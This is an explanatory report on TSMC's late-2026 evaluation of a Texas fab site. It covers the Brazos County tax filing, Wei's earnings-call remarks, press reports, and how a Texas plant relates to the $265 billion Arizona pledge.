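# TSMC's search for a Texas site: the October 2026 evaluation of US chip capacity beyond Arizona

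## What is TSMC, and what does building a chip plant involve?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, makes computer chips that other companies design. It is based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, and produces over 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). It has been building a manufacturing campus in north Phoenix, Arizona, and has pledged to invest $265 billion in that state. On 15 October 2026 its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company had also sent teams to assess a location in Texas. In late November a Texas tax filing for a possible $22.6 billion site in Brazos County became public. TSMC has not decided to build in Texas, and a plant there would not produce chips for years.

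### A foundry and its customers

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. Nvidia, for example, designs the processors that many AI models run on but has no factory to make them, so it sends its designs to TSMC. In 2025, TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. A chip factory is called a fab. It makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of a design.

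Nvidia and Apple are TSMC's best-known American customers. In April 2026, Wei described Intel and Tesla as both customers and competitors (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Intel runs its own fabs. Tesla and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, plan to build a chip manufacturing complex in Texas called Terafab.

A customer cannot easily switch to another foundry. It has to learn the new foundry's technology, make test chips and then wait while the foundry prepares capacity. In July, Wei estimated in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the whole process takes about five years. He was answering a question about rivals, so he had reason to stress the difficulty. Still, the difficulty of switching helps explain why American customers who want more chips press TSMC to expand.

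Foundries develop their manufacturing technology in generations, known as process nodes. TSMC's newest node in volume production is 2 nm (N2), which followed 3 nm (N3). The numbers are labels and no longer describe a measured length. A newer node fits more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area and uses less electricity for each calculation. TSMC expects its next full node, A14, to run 10% to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or to use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, with close to 20% higher density.

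Those gains matter a great deal to anyone who trains or runs AI models, because a data centre has a limited supply of electricity. If a processor needs 25% to 30% less power for the same work, the owner can run roughly a third to two-fifths more of them on the same supply. (The real gain is smaller, since memory and networking equipment draw power too.) Wei told analysts in July that the main types of processor in AI data centres all use the same leading-edge TSMC technologies. He meant graphics processors (GPUs), other specialised AI chips (XPUs) and general-purpose central processors (CPUs), which AI agents have brought back into demand.

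TSMC's revenue has moved the same way. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI processors, brought in 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 21% for smartphones, according to the Chinese-language transcript 张 published in *台积电法说会*. The 3 nm and 2 nm nodes together made up 41% of wafer revenue, up from 33% the previous quarter.

After a wafer is finished, its chips must still be packaged to become AI processors. The machine that prints circuits can cover only a limited area in one exposure, and designers of AI chips want more silicon than that. They use advanced packaging to join several chips, such as a processor and its memory, into one closely connected unit. TSMC already mass-produces packages the size of five exposures and is developing versions the size of nine and fourteen. Packaging can limit supply as much as the fabs do. In July, Wei said that TSMC's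 packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and that he welcomed competitors who could take on some of the work. A Texas fab would therefore need packaging capacity, in Texas or elsewhere, to turn its wafers into AI processors.

### From empty land to chips for sale

A company planning a new fab first chooses a site. It needs a large plot with access to power, water and skilled workers, and it usually wants room for more fabs later. TSMC bought a second piece of land in Arizona to build more fabs, Wei said in April. Cedar News' *TSMC’s plant could reshape Brazos County’s economy and utilities* (2026) reports that the Brazos County application covers just over 3,200 acres, or five square miles, which is far more than one building requires.

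The company must then secure permits and utilities. A fab runs day and night, so it needs a large and steady supply of electricity. It also needs extremely pure water to rinse its wafers repeatedly. The question of water has already come up in Brazos County, where Darko (2026), in *TSMC eyes Brazos Valley for new chip factory*, asked what the plant would mean for the region's groundwater. Chipmakers also need specialty chemicals and gases, including helium and hydrogen. An established campus already has most of these connections and suppliers, but at a new site the company has to arrange them from the start.

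Contractors then put up the building shell and, inside it, the cleanroom. The air in this production hall is filtered to remove almost all dust, because a single particle can ruin a circuit.

The cleanroom houses the tools, the industry's name for the machines that print, etch and coat the wafers. The few companies that make the most advanced tools cannot deliver them at short notice. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told analysts in October that equipment was in tight supply and that the company worked with its suppliers well in advance. In July, Wei gave two reasons for a larger 2026 budget, demand and rising tool prices.

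Most of the money goes into the tools. *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) reports that tools and other equipment account for $14 billion, or 62%, of the $22.6 billion in the Brazos County filing, with most of that spending in 2030. The remaining $8.6 billion is for the buildings and everything else. The project also includes a shop for making masks, the patterned plates through which the printing machines project a circuit onto the wafer. By comparison, TSMC's 2026 capital budget for all its sites is $60 billion to $64 billion.

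Trial production starts once engineers have installed and adjusted enough tools. They run test wafers, measure the share of chips that work (the yield), and correct the process until the yield is high enough to sell the chips. A new node also goes through risk production, in which the foundry makes early wafers before it has fully proved the process. TSMC plans risk production of A14 for 2027 and volume production for 2028. Copying a node that already runs elsewhere is easier, but engineers still have to show that the new fab's machines give the same results.

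Volume production is the stage when the fab makes chips in quantity for sale. Output starts below full capacity and rises over many months as the company adds tools and improves the yield, a period the industry calls the ramp.

Wei estimated in April that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. He was answering a question about Terafab and had reason to make a newcomer's task sound slow, but TSMC's own record in Arizona also suggests a long timeline. The company had finished the building for its second fab there by April 2026, was still installing tools in October, and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. On that schedule, volume production will start at least fourteen months after the building was completed, even though TSMC already had a working fab at the site.

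In July Wei also gave a longer estimate of five to seven years. That includes time to develop the technology, so it would not apply to a Texas fab that used an existing node.

If TSMC decided on Texas at the end of 2026 and broke ground in 2027, Wei's rule would put completion of the fab in 2029 or 2030 and full production between 2030 and 2032. The dates in the filing fall within that range. WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026) put construction at 2027 to 2031, and Downing reported that production would start in 2031. This is a little slower than the rule suggests, perhaps because the land has no fab on it yet, or because a company applying for a tax break prefers dates it can meet.

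If a Texas fab opened in 2031, N2, which entered volume production in Taiwan in late 2025, would be more than five years old, and A14 would be about three. The filing describes chips of 2 nm or more advanced, which leaves room for newer processes. Wei said in July that he expected demand to stay very strong until probably 2029 or 2030, so the fab would open just after the period his forecast covered.

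### Evaluating, applying and committing

News reports about new fabs often run together three different things: looking at a site, asking for public money and deciding to build.

Evaluating a site costs a company little and doesn't commit it to building there. The company sends engineers and property specialists to study the land, the power supply and the local workforce, often in several places at once. By mid-October, TSMC had publicly gone no further than this in Texas. 黃 (2026) reported in *台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜？* that TSMC was still evaluating the state and had made no formal investment decision.

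Applying for an incentive goes further, because the company has to put a location, a budget and a schedule on paper, but it is still only a request. Under one Texas programme, the Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act (JETI), a company can agree with a school district and the governor to limit the value on which it pays part of its school property tax. The applicant pays the district a $30,000 fee, which is tiny compared with the cost of a multibillion-dollar factory. According to the Texas Comptroller, the state's chief tax official, the company must also prove that the tax break is a compelling factor in its choice of site. Both the school district and the governor's office then have to approve the agreement.

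The tax break must be a compelling factor in a company's choice of site, which would be hard to show if the company had already settled on Texas. Applicants therefore have good reason to keep another location under consideration, so neither an application nor talk of an alternative site proves whether a company has made its decision. Publication of an application also reveals little about intent, because the Comptroller must post every one, according to the Texas Comptroller's *Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act (JETI) Applications*.

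Some applications do lead to signed agreements. Only two had been signed at the time of the Texas State Auditor's Office's *An Audit Report on Selected Major Agreements*, but the Texas Comptroller has since listed more, including one for a first phase of Terafab. A signed agreement sets the tax terms, but the company still has to make the investment and create the jobs that the programme requires.

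Commitment is harder to date because board approval, the land purchase, tool orders and groundbreaking can be many months apart. Even when TSMC publicly added $100 billion to its Arizona plans in July, Wei said there would probably be four or more additional fabs but declined to give a firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and on customers. If most of the tool spending for Brazos County falls in 2030, TSMC could put up a building there and still postpone most of the cost.

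By early December 2026 TSMC had evaluated Texas and a tax application was on file, but the company had not committed itself to build.

### Timeline, July to December 2026

- 16 July: TSMC adds $100 billion to its investment in Arizona, which brings the total pledge to $265 billion.
- Early October: Musk confirms on X that TSMC and Terafab's backers are in talks and have not reached an agreement.
- 15 October: Wei says that TSMC has sent teams to Texas and confirms the Terafab talks.
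- 3 November: Wang (2026), in *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman*, reports on documents about a $45 billion, two-fab proposal by an unidentified manufacturer in Sherman, north of Dallas.
- 23 November: News of the Brazos County plan appears in KXXV's *TSMC eyes Brazos County for $22.6 billion semiconductor facility* (2026).
- 26 November: Downing reports the filing's cost breakdown and its 2031 start of production.
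- 28 November: Mencinger (2026), in *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings*, describes Arizona as on the back burner for additional future expansion.
- 3 December: Darko reports on the plant's possible effect on groundwater in the Brazos Valley.

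## What did C.C. Wei say about Texas, and what had been reported before?

In his prepared remarks on the earnings call of 15 October, Wei said TSMC was expanding faster than ever, with nearly 20 factories under construction, according to 张's transcript. He said the company would build 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six overseas. He gave dates for new 3 nm fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. Texas came up only later, when an analyst asked about the company's plans in the United States.

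### Wei's answer on the call

The Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞 closely paraphrases Wei's answer in *台積電第三季多賺68% 正評估德州建廠可能*. Wei said that TSMC had recently widened its search for new capacity to see whether there was another opportunity outside Arizona. Texas was one of the options, so the company had sent people there. ABC News quotes him in English: "We sent the teams to Texas to do all the evaluation." He added that TSMC was still considering the plan. According to 张, this was the first time Wei had publicly confirmed that TSMC was evaluating sites beyond Arizona.

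Wei does not seem to have named any options besides Texas, and the accounts by ABC News, 张, 黃 and 信報財經新聞 mention no states other than Texas and Arizona. In its November application for a Texas tax break, TSMC wrote that it was also considering additional land in Arizona, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電德州設廠細節曝！擬斥資226億美元搶攻2奈米及更先進製程 減稅成關鍵*. The main alternative to Texas therefore appears to be expanding in Arizona.

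Wei said TSMC was searching for a site because most of its large American customers kept asking for more capacity. 黃's account of the call adds help from the US government as another reason, but doesn't explain what kind of help Wei meant.

The customers' requests do not fully explain the interest in Texas, because a new fab in Tainan could also supply a customer that is short of chips. As reported, Wei said that customers wanted more chips, not that they wanted them made in the United States. The reporter, 黃, writes that American customers increasingly want advanced chips made locally, but gives this as background and does not attribute it to Wei.

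Wei confirmed the talks about Terafab in the same answer, and some coverage treated Terafab and the Texas evaluation as one subject. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) put both in its headline but led its summary with Terafab. TSMC could, however, build its own fab in Texas, make chips inside Musk's complex, do both, or do neither. When an analyst asked whether TSMC would own and run the plants, Wei said several arrangements were possible but TSMC had to run the fab.

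That was the only firm condition he set. He gave no amount, site, number of fabs, process node or opening date. TSMC kept its 2026 capital budget unchanged and said it was too early to give figures for later years, but Huang told analysts that capital spending from 2026 to 2028 would be significantly higher than in the previous three years. That period ends before most of the planned tool spending in Brazos County, so the forecast gives little information about Texas.

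### Press reports before the call

By the time Wei spoke, newspapers and news agencies had been reporting on a Texas plan for about two weeks. They relied on unnamed sources, some closer to the company than others.

By 29 September, the Economic Daily News, a Taiwanese business newspaper, had reported that TSMC was considering a second US manufacturing hub with as many as six advanced fabs, and that Dallas was the leading candidate. The newspaper said the total investment could exceed the $265 billion pledged for Arizona. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Texas Expansion That Could Top US$265B* (2026), an English summary from a market research firm, explains that the investment could be larger because the new fabs would probably use more advanced nodes.

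The newspaper's information came from TSMC's suppliers. According to 黃, who summarised the report the same day, it began as talk in the chip-equipment industry. Some suppliers had heard about the plan, but TSMC had not told them to prepare for it, and its board had not approved anything.

Suppliers are useful sources once a chipmaker has started ordering tools, but these suppliers had received no instructions and were repeating what they had heard. Their accounts are evidence that TSMC was interested in Texas, but only weak evidence for a particular number of fabs or a total cost.

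Taiwan's government did not confirm the story. Wu Cheng-wen, who heads the National Science and Technology Council, said the same day that Texas already had a chip industry and might well be one of the options, but that any decision was for TSMC's board to make and announce (三立新聞網, *傳台積電擬赴德州設第2園區 吳誠文：根留台灣不會改變*). Wu was giving an opinion on whether the idea made sense, and gave no sign of having seen a plan.

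Reuters followed on 30 September, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to the summary by Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์, *TSMC เล็งลงทุนเพิ่มในรัฐเท็กซัส หวังขยายการผลิตชิปในสหรัฐฯ* (2026), Reuters reported that TSMC was considering an investment in Texas in addition to its Arizona programme but had not reached a conclusion. At least as summarised there, the Reuters report was the most cautious of the three, because it gave no cost or number of fabs for Texas.

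On 1 October Bloomberg reported that TSMC was considering a campus in Texas, also citing people familiar with the company's plans. Stan (2026), in *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips*, described a site with several fabs that would cost at least $20 billion each. The plans were at an early stage, and TSMC had also looked at Singapore. Stan wrote that the decision depended on whether Congress extended a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing, which was due to expire for new projects at the end of December.

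A company that wants Congress to extend a tax credit benefits when the press links that credit to a large new factory. Bloomberg's unnamed sources could therefore have had a motive to stress the condition, which is a reason to treat it with some care, though it does not make the report wrong.

TSMC said at the time that it had no comment on market rumours. Two weeks later, its chairman publicly confirmed their central point.

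### Comparing the reports with the call

ABC News wrote that Wei's answer confirmed earlier media reports. It did confirm their central claim, that TSMC was looking at Texas, but most of the details remained open.

| Claim | Where it appeared | After the call |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC is considering Texas for US capacity outside Arizona | Economic Daily News, Reuters, Bloomberg | Confirmed |
| TSMC has not made a decision | Economic Daily News, Reuters, Bloomberg | Confirmed |
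| The site would have several fabs, perhaps six | Bloomberg (several), Economic Daily News (up to six) | Left open |
| Dallas is the leading candidate | Economic Daily News | Left open |
| Each fab would cost at least $20 billion | Bloomberg | Left open |
| The investment would be in addition to the Arizona programme | Reuters | Left open |
| The decision depends on an extended tax credit | Stan | Left open |
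| TSMC has also considered Singapore | Stan | Left open |
| A Texas hub could cost more than $265 billion | Economic Daily News | Unsupported |

Two of the open claims are close to something Wei said. He spoke of expanding outside Arizona, which fits the Reuters report of an additional investment, but he did not say whether the money would be new. He also mentioned help from the US government, which could include a tax credit, but he did not say that TSMC would drop Texas without one.

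The November application has since supported Bloomberg's price, putting one fab at $22.6 billion, slightly above the reported minimum. It is weaker evidence about the size of the campus, because it covers a single fab on land that could hold one or more, as 黃 reported. The Dallas claim looks weaker than it did in September, because Brazos County is well south of the city. However, the unidentified manufacturer behind the Sherman proposal, north of Dallas, could still be TSMC.

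The $265 billion figure needs the most care because it has the weakest sourcing and makes the biggest headline. To exceed that total, six fabs would have to average over $44 billion each, more than double Bloomberg's minimum. At the price in the November application, six fabs would cost about $136 billion, roughly half the newspaper's figure.

In Arizona, Stan writes, the $265 billion is to pay for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. Even if all of it went into the fabs, they would average $26.5 billion each. A Texas fab would have to cost two-thirds more than that for the Economic Daily News report to be correct.

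More advanced nodes do need more expensive tools, which supports the newspaper's explanation, but newer technology alone seems unlikely to account for a gap this large. Arizona is getting advanced nodes too. Its third fab will make 2 nm and 1.6 nm chips, according to *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff* (Deutscher, 2026). The $22.6 billion in the Texas application also pays for a fab at 2 nm or better.

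Neither Wei's answer nor the November application gives any reason to expect TSMC to spend on the scale of $265 billion in Texas, which is more than four times its capital budget for 2026. The figure is not impossible, because Bloomberg's $20 billion was a minimum, tool prices are rising, and a full campus might include packaging plants and laboratories as well as six fabs. A programme that ran well into the 2030s could also grow, as the one in Arizona has.

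If TSMC's Texas investment were in addition to its Arizona pledge, the first Texas fab would take the company's total US commitment past $265 billion. The Economic Daily News compared the Texas hub itself with Arizona, a stronger claim that is harder to defend.

The day after the call, 自由時報 asked in the headline of *台積電德州新廠傳砸3.8兆？* (2026) whether TSMC would spend NT$3.8 trillion in Texas. At the exchange rate TSMC used in its own forecast, NT$31.8 to the dollar, this is about $120 billion, or six fabs at $20 billion each. That total is more plausible than $265 billion, but it multiplies a number of fabs by a minimum price per fab, and Wei gave neither figure. He did confirm that TSMC had sent teams to Texas, but this does not make the total any more certain.

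### The market's reaction

Trading on 29 September is the best available evidence of how investors felt about Texas, because the Economic Daily News story was fresh and TSMC had no results to report. The shares were up NT$15, or 0.61%, at NT$2,490 during trading in Taipei, while the wider market slipped, according to 黃. A rise that small could easily have been unrelated to Texas.

There was too much other news on 15 October to isolate an effect. TSMC's shares fell 2% in New York, even though its results beat Wall Street's expectations. Deutscher ties the fall to a wider sell-off in AI stocks, which had begun the day before with a post on X about the debts of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Samsung and SK hynix, the South Korean memory-chip makers, each lost more than 8%, and Intel was down 6.6% at one point. Chip stocks recovered some ground after Nvidia's chief executive,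 Jensen Huang, said that CoreWeave's cost of capital was coming down.

TSMC therefore fell by less than these other chipmakers on the day its chairman confirmed the Texas evaluation. If the prospect of another expensive American site had alarmed investors, TSMC might have fallen by more. But strong results could have hidden some alarm, so the comparison shows only that any effect was too small to see.

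The timing of the trades does not settle the matter either. Taiwan's main share index, the Taiex, had its sixth-largest points loss ever that day, but the Taipei exchange closes at 1.30 p.m., before TSMC's call began. In overnight trading, TSMC's US-listed shares fell nearly 3% at one point, then recovered to a loss of 0.6% as details of the results came out, 张 reported. Those details included a revenue forecast about 6% above market expectations, which is a more likely cause of the recovery than the brief remarks about Texas.

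Neither Deutscher nor 张 quotes an analyst's opinion of the Texas news. The follow-up question on the call was about who would own and run the plants. Forecasts of TSMC's 2027 capital spending had been rising, and 张 cites $85 billion from Goldman Sachs, $90 billion from UBS and an average of $75 billion across analysts. A Texas fab would add little to any of those figures because construction would only be starting that year.

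## What does the $265 billion pledge cover, and would Texas come on top of it?

TSMC's pledge to Arizona started at $12 billion in 2020, and the company has raised it four times. As TSMC now describes the pledge, it covers only Arizona, so a Texas plant would come on top of it. But much of the Arizona money has no timetable, so TSMC could build in Texas and spend more slowly in Arizona without changing the $265 billion total.

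### How the total grew

In 2020, TSMC chose Phoenix for its first advanced American manufacturing site, then a $12 billion project. On 6 December 2022, TSMC (2022) announced that it had started work on a second fab and that the two would cost about $40 billion. By April 2024, a third fab had raised the total to $65 billion, or nearly $22 billion per fab.

On 3 March 2025 President Donald Trump, appearing with Wei at the White House, announced that TSMC would invest another $100 billion, according to Price (2025) in *TSMC will spend $100 billion to expand chip manufacturing in U.S*. This raised the total to $165 billion. TweakTown's *President Trump announces TSMC will be investing another $100 billion* reported that the new money would fund three more fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research and development centre.

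Wei announced the latest $100 billion on TSMC's earnings call of 16 July 2026. He said it would pay for several more wafer fabs at 2 nm and below, and for additional advanced packaging plants. He put the number at four or more and, in reply to a UBS analyst, confirmed that it included both wafer fabs and packaging plants.

Other accounts of the July addition are less precise. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes four more fabs, all at 2 nm or better, and Stan's count of ten Arizona fabs and two packaging plants is based on the same reading. If two of the four new plants are for packaging, Arizona will have eight wafer fabs, and the average cost per fab could be at most about $33 billion, compared with $26.5 billion with ten. That is still well below the $44 billion per fab that the Economic Daily News report on Texas implied.

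Spread over four plants, the money announced in July averages $25 billion per plant, slightly more than the $22.6 billion proposed for Brazos County. Wei did not say which plants would come first or when they would open. On its Arizona web page, TSMC lists six fabs, two packaging plants and the research centre as plans already under way, but says only that it has announced an "intent" to build the July plants.

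### The Arizona campus, phase by phase

Most of the production dates below come from TSMC's status page, which GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) summarised in early December. Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) adds the dates for moving in tools. The narrower target for the second fab comes from EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026); TSMC's page lists only the second half of 2027.

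| Part of the campus | Process node | Status in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 (4 nm) | Making chips in volume | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 (3 nm) | Building finished in 2025; tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 (target) |
| Third fab | N2 (2 nm) and A16 (1.6 nm) | Under construction; tools due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade (target) |
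| Fourth fab | Not given in December | Early construction | No firm date |
| Fifth fab | A14 (1.4 nm), according to Trump | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | No firm date |
| Sixth fab | Not given in December | Planned | No firm date |
| Two packaging plants | Not applicable | Early construction of the first | By 2028, according to press reports |
| Research centre | Not applicable | Planned | Not applicable |
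| Four or more plants added in July 2026 | 2 nm or below for the wafer fabs | Announced | No date |

The targets are uncertain because TSMC has both missed and beaten its dates in Arizona. It planned to start the first fab in 2024, warned in July 2023 that production would slip to 2025, and then reached volume production in late 2024. The second fab was originally due to start in 2026. TSMC later moved the start to 2028, then announced in January 2026 that the fab would open in the second half of 2027. Wei attributed the earlier date to pressure from American customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

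Volume production starts some time after a building is finished, partly because each customer first has to check that its own designs work on the new production line.

In January, Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reported that TSMC was aiming to have the third to sixth fabs in production by 2030. The fifth fab could meet that target, but with little time to spare. TSMC broke ground on the third fab in the spring of 2025, as Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) noted, and expects to move tools in almost two and a half years later. At that pace, the fifth fab would get its first tools around May 2029. If it then followed the second fab's schedule, volume production would start in late 2029 or the first half of 2030. TSMC has not broken ground on the sixth fab, which would probably miss the 2030 target.

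By the same reasoning, the plants announced in July would open in the 2030s. According to the Texas filing, production in Brazos County would start in 2031, so a Texas fab could easily open before some of the Arizona fabs TSMC has already promised.

TSMC still has room to build in Phoenix. Its original campus covers about 1,100 acres, and in January it spent $197 million on a second plot, which has room for at least five more fabs, according to Electronics360. The second plot appears to be the South Campus that TSMC dedicated in December, which EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC's Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026) puts at 900 acres. The Brazos County site, at just over 3,200 acres, is larger than TSMC's entire 2,000 acres in Arizona.

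### What was said at the December groundbreaking

TSMC's investment in Arizona was still $265 billion after the ceremony for the fifth fab on 4 December. Wei said there that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion in the state, and Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. A TSMC spokesperson told Reuters later that day that Wei meant the $100 billion he had already announced in July, and the company added by email that its investment in Arizona "remains US$265 billion" (Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026).

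After the correction, a White House official repeated the $365 billion figure to Reuters, and a White House release used it again the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). In the release, the White House also promised more than 100,000 direct jobs. TSMC projects 40,000 construction jobs, 18,000 on-site jobs and 20,000 indirect jobs, or 78,000 in total, according to its statement in Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). TSMC is the better authority on the size of its investment because it would have to spend the money.

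Trump counted the July money twice, which explains the missing $100 billion. Both totals referred to Arizona, and nothing suggests that the difference was money for Texas.

It is also unclear which commitment covers the fifth fab. EconoTimes treats it as part of the July commitment, but the March 2025 plan already included a fourth, fifth and sixth fab. Unless TSMC has reorganised its phases, the December ceremony started work on a fab the company had promised 21 months earlier. The South Campus dedication may be the first visible step towards the July plants, but TSMC has not announced a groundbreaking for any of them.

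It is also not certain that the new fab will make 1.4 nm chips. Trump said it would be the first facility to do so, but TSMC's statement listed A14, its 1.4 nm process, among the technologies for the two campuses as a whole, without assigning it to a building or giving a date. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, a chip designer and TSMC customer, said AMD looked forward to being among the first to use A14 in Arizona.

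Neither TSMC's statement nor Reuters' report of the event mentions Texas, but the omission is weak evidence about TSMC's plans. The statement quoted Arizona's governor and one of its senators, so TSMC was unlikely to use it to discuss a rival state. TSMC also had an application pending in Texas, where it has to show that a tax break could change its choice of site, so it had good reason to avoid sounding decided either way.

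### What kind of promise it is

The pledge is a plan that TSMC has announced in stages, and only part of it is tied to a publicly known contract. That contract is an award under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that set aside $39 billion to support US chip factories. NIST, the US Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, lists a $6.6 billion grant and up to $5 billion in loans for TSMC's first three Arizona fabs. In return, it expects the company to spend more than $65 billion.

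TSMC receives the grant in stages. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) explains that each company negotiated milestones with the department, which reimburses the company as it reaches them. If TSMC stopped work on the third fab, it would lose at least the payments for milestones it had not reached. That gives TSMC a reason to finish, though the $6.6 billion grant is only a tenth of the cost of the three fabs.

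The three fabs account for about a quarter of the $265 billion. The other $200 billion has been announced, but no known contract obliges TSMC to build. The U.S. Department of Commerce's July release, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), refers to a "total planned investment" and credits the January 2026 trade agreement between the United States and Taiwan. It mentions no agreement with TSMC itself, no penalties and no deadline.

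A large round number helps the administration, which can present it as a result of its policies, and TSMC, which can show that it gets little public money for what it spends. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee that a federal contribution of 4% or less of a project's value seemed more appropriate than the existing terms. TSMC's grant is about 10% of $65 billion, but 4% of $165 billion and 2.5% of $265 billion, so the company has improved the ratio by pledging more, without giving back any of the grant.

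TSMC has nonetheless begun to carry out the pledge. It has one fab running, is installing tools in another, has three more at some stage of construction, and has bought land for the rest. It has also raised the total with every revision. The doubt is mostly about timing. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reported in April that construction under the $165 billion plan would already run beyond 2030, and TSMC has since added four or more plants without giving dates for them.

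TSMC has not announced how much of the $265 billion it has spent. In 2022 it put the cost of the first two fabs at $40 billion, which allows a rough estimate. If each fab costs half of that, and buildings make up 38% of a fab's cost, as in the Brazos County filing, then one complete fab and the finished building for the second come to a little under $28 billion, or about a tenth of the pledge. The true figure is probably higher, since this leaves out any tools in the second fab and all work on the third and fourth. Even if the estimate is off by several billion dollars, the great majority of the money would still be unspent.

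### Would Texas be extra money?

TSMC has come closest to answering this in its December email to Reuters, which confirmed $265 billion as the figure for Arizona less than two weeks after the Texas filing became public. If TSMC had meant to take the $22.6 billion for Brazos County out of the pledge, the Arizona figure should have fallen to about $242 billion. But the email answered a question about Trump's arithmetic, and TSMC may not have been considering Texas when it wrote it.

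The order of events also suggests that spending in Texas would come on top of the pledge. Wei announced the July addition to meet demand from large American customers, and he did not withdraw or reduce anything he had promised in July when he confirmed the Texas evaluation in October. This fits Reuters' September report that a Texas investment would be in addition to the Arizona programme.

TSMC already has room in Phoenix for at least five fabs beyond the first six, and the July pledge calls for about four plants, so it can keep the pledge without Texas. In its Texas application, the company named *additional* land in Arizona as the alternative to Brazos County, which would be odd if the project were one of the plants it already has space for. This is not proof, because an applicant for a tax break has an interest in naming a plausible alternative. But it suggests that TSMC regards the $22.6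 billion fab as a new project that would come on top of the pledge in either state.

If TSMC builds in Texas, the company or the government could use the wording of the July announcement to count the new fab towards the $265 billion. On the earnings call, Wei said that the new $100 billion was for Arizona, but in the Commerce Department's release the same day, he called it an investment "in the U.S." The department wrote "Arizona" in one sentence and "the United States" in the next, and it described the $265 billion total as money for the United States. The difference hardly mattered in July, because TSMC had no plans anywhere else in the country. TSMC's December email makes it harder to count Texas this way, but like the announcement, it is not a contract.

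Money is more likely to move through delay. Suppose TSMC opens a Texas fab in 2031 and, because that fab meets some of its customers' needs, starts the eighth Arizona fab three years later than it otherwise would have. The pledge would still be $265 billion, and TSMC could truthfully say it had cancelled nothing, but Arizona would have lost three years of production and jobs to Texas. Since TSMC has never published a start date for the July plants, nobody outside the company could show that it had postponed one.

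A lack of money is unlikely to force TSMC to make that trade. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC generated NT$783 billion in cash from its operations and spent NT$496 billion on buildings and equipment. It ended June with $110 billion in cash and marketable securities. Even if TSMC spent the entire $14 billion for Brazos County's tools in 2030, that would be less than a quarter of its 2026 capital budget.

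Tools and orders are more likely to be scarce. A Texas fab that took most of its tools in 2030 would need them at about the same time as the later Arizona fabs, and equipment is already in tight supply. Huang said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks in TSMC's expansion plans, but those plans did not yet include Texas. Demand could also weaken after Wei's forecast ends in 2029 or 2030, and TSMC would then have to choose which unfinished sites to slow down. The Arizona plants without dates or contracts would be among the easiest to postpone, as would a Texas fab still waiting for its tools.

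TSMC has said that it is considering Texas and that its Arizona figure has not changed. It has not given a combined total for the two states or promised that a Texas fab would not affect the Arizona schedule. On current evidence, a fab in Brazos County would probably raise TSMC's announced US investment to about $288 billion. But TSMC could not easily say whether it would actually spend more in the United States by, for example, 2035 without first setting dates for the plants it announced in July.

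## Why would TSMC want a second American location?

Wei said TSMC was looking beyond Arizona because it cannot make as many chips as its American customers want. That is a good reason to build more fabs, but it doesn't determine where to build them, and a Texas fab that opened in 2031 would not relieve the shortage of 2026. The case for Texas depends more on whether Phoenix can supply enough workers and electricity for all the fabs TSMC may want in the 2030s. The main objection is cost, because American plants already lower TSMC's margins and a second site would need its own suppliers and staff.

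### Demand and the plants under way

TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, above the top of its own forecast and 16.2% more than in the previous quarter. According to 张's transcript of the October call, the company expects full-year revenue to grow about 44% in dollar terms, up from its earlier forecast of slightly over 40%. Even so, Wei described demand as "still far above our capability today to supply" (quoted in Quasim, 2026, *TSMC explores Texas expansion as AI chip demand outpaces production*).

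Revenue from high-performance computing rose 22% in the quarter, while revenue from consumer electronics fell 12%. Wei said that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets and that TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027. The company is therefore expanding mainly for AI, and few other markets could fill its new fabs if AI spending fell.

TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, which Quasim compares with an earlier forecast of $52 billion to $56 billion. The new midpoint is about 35% of expected revenue and about 50% more than the $40.9 billion the company spent in 2025.

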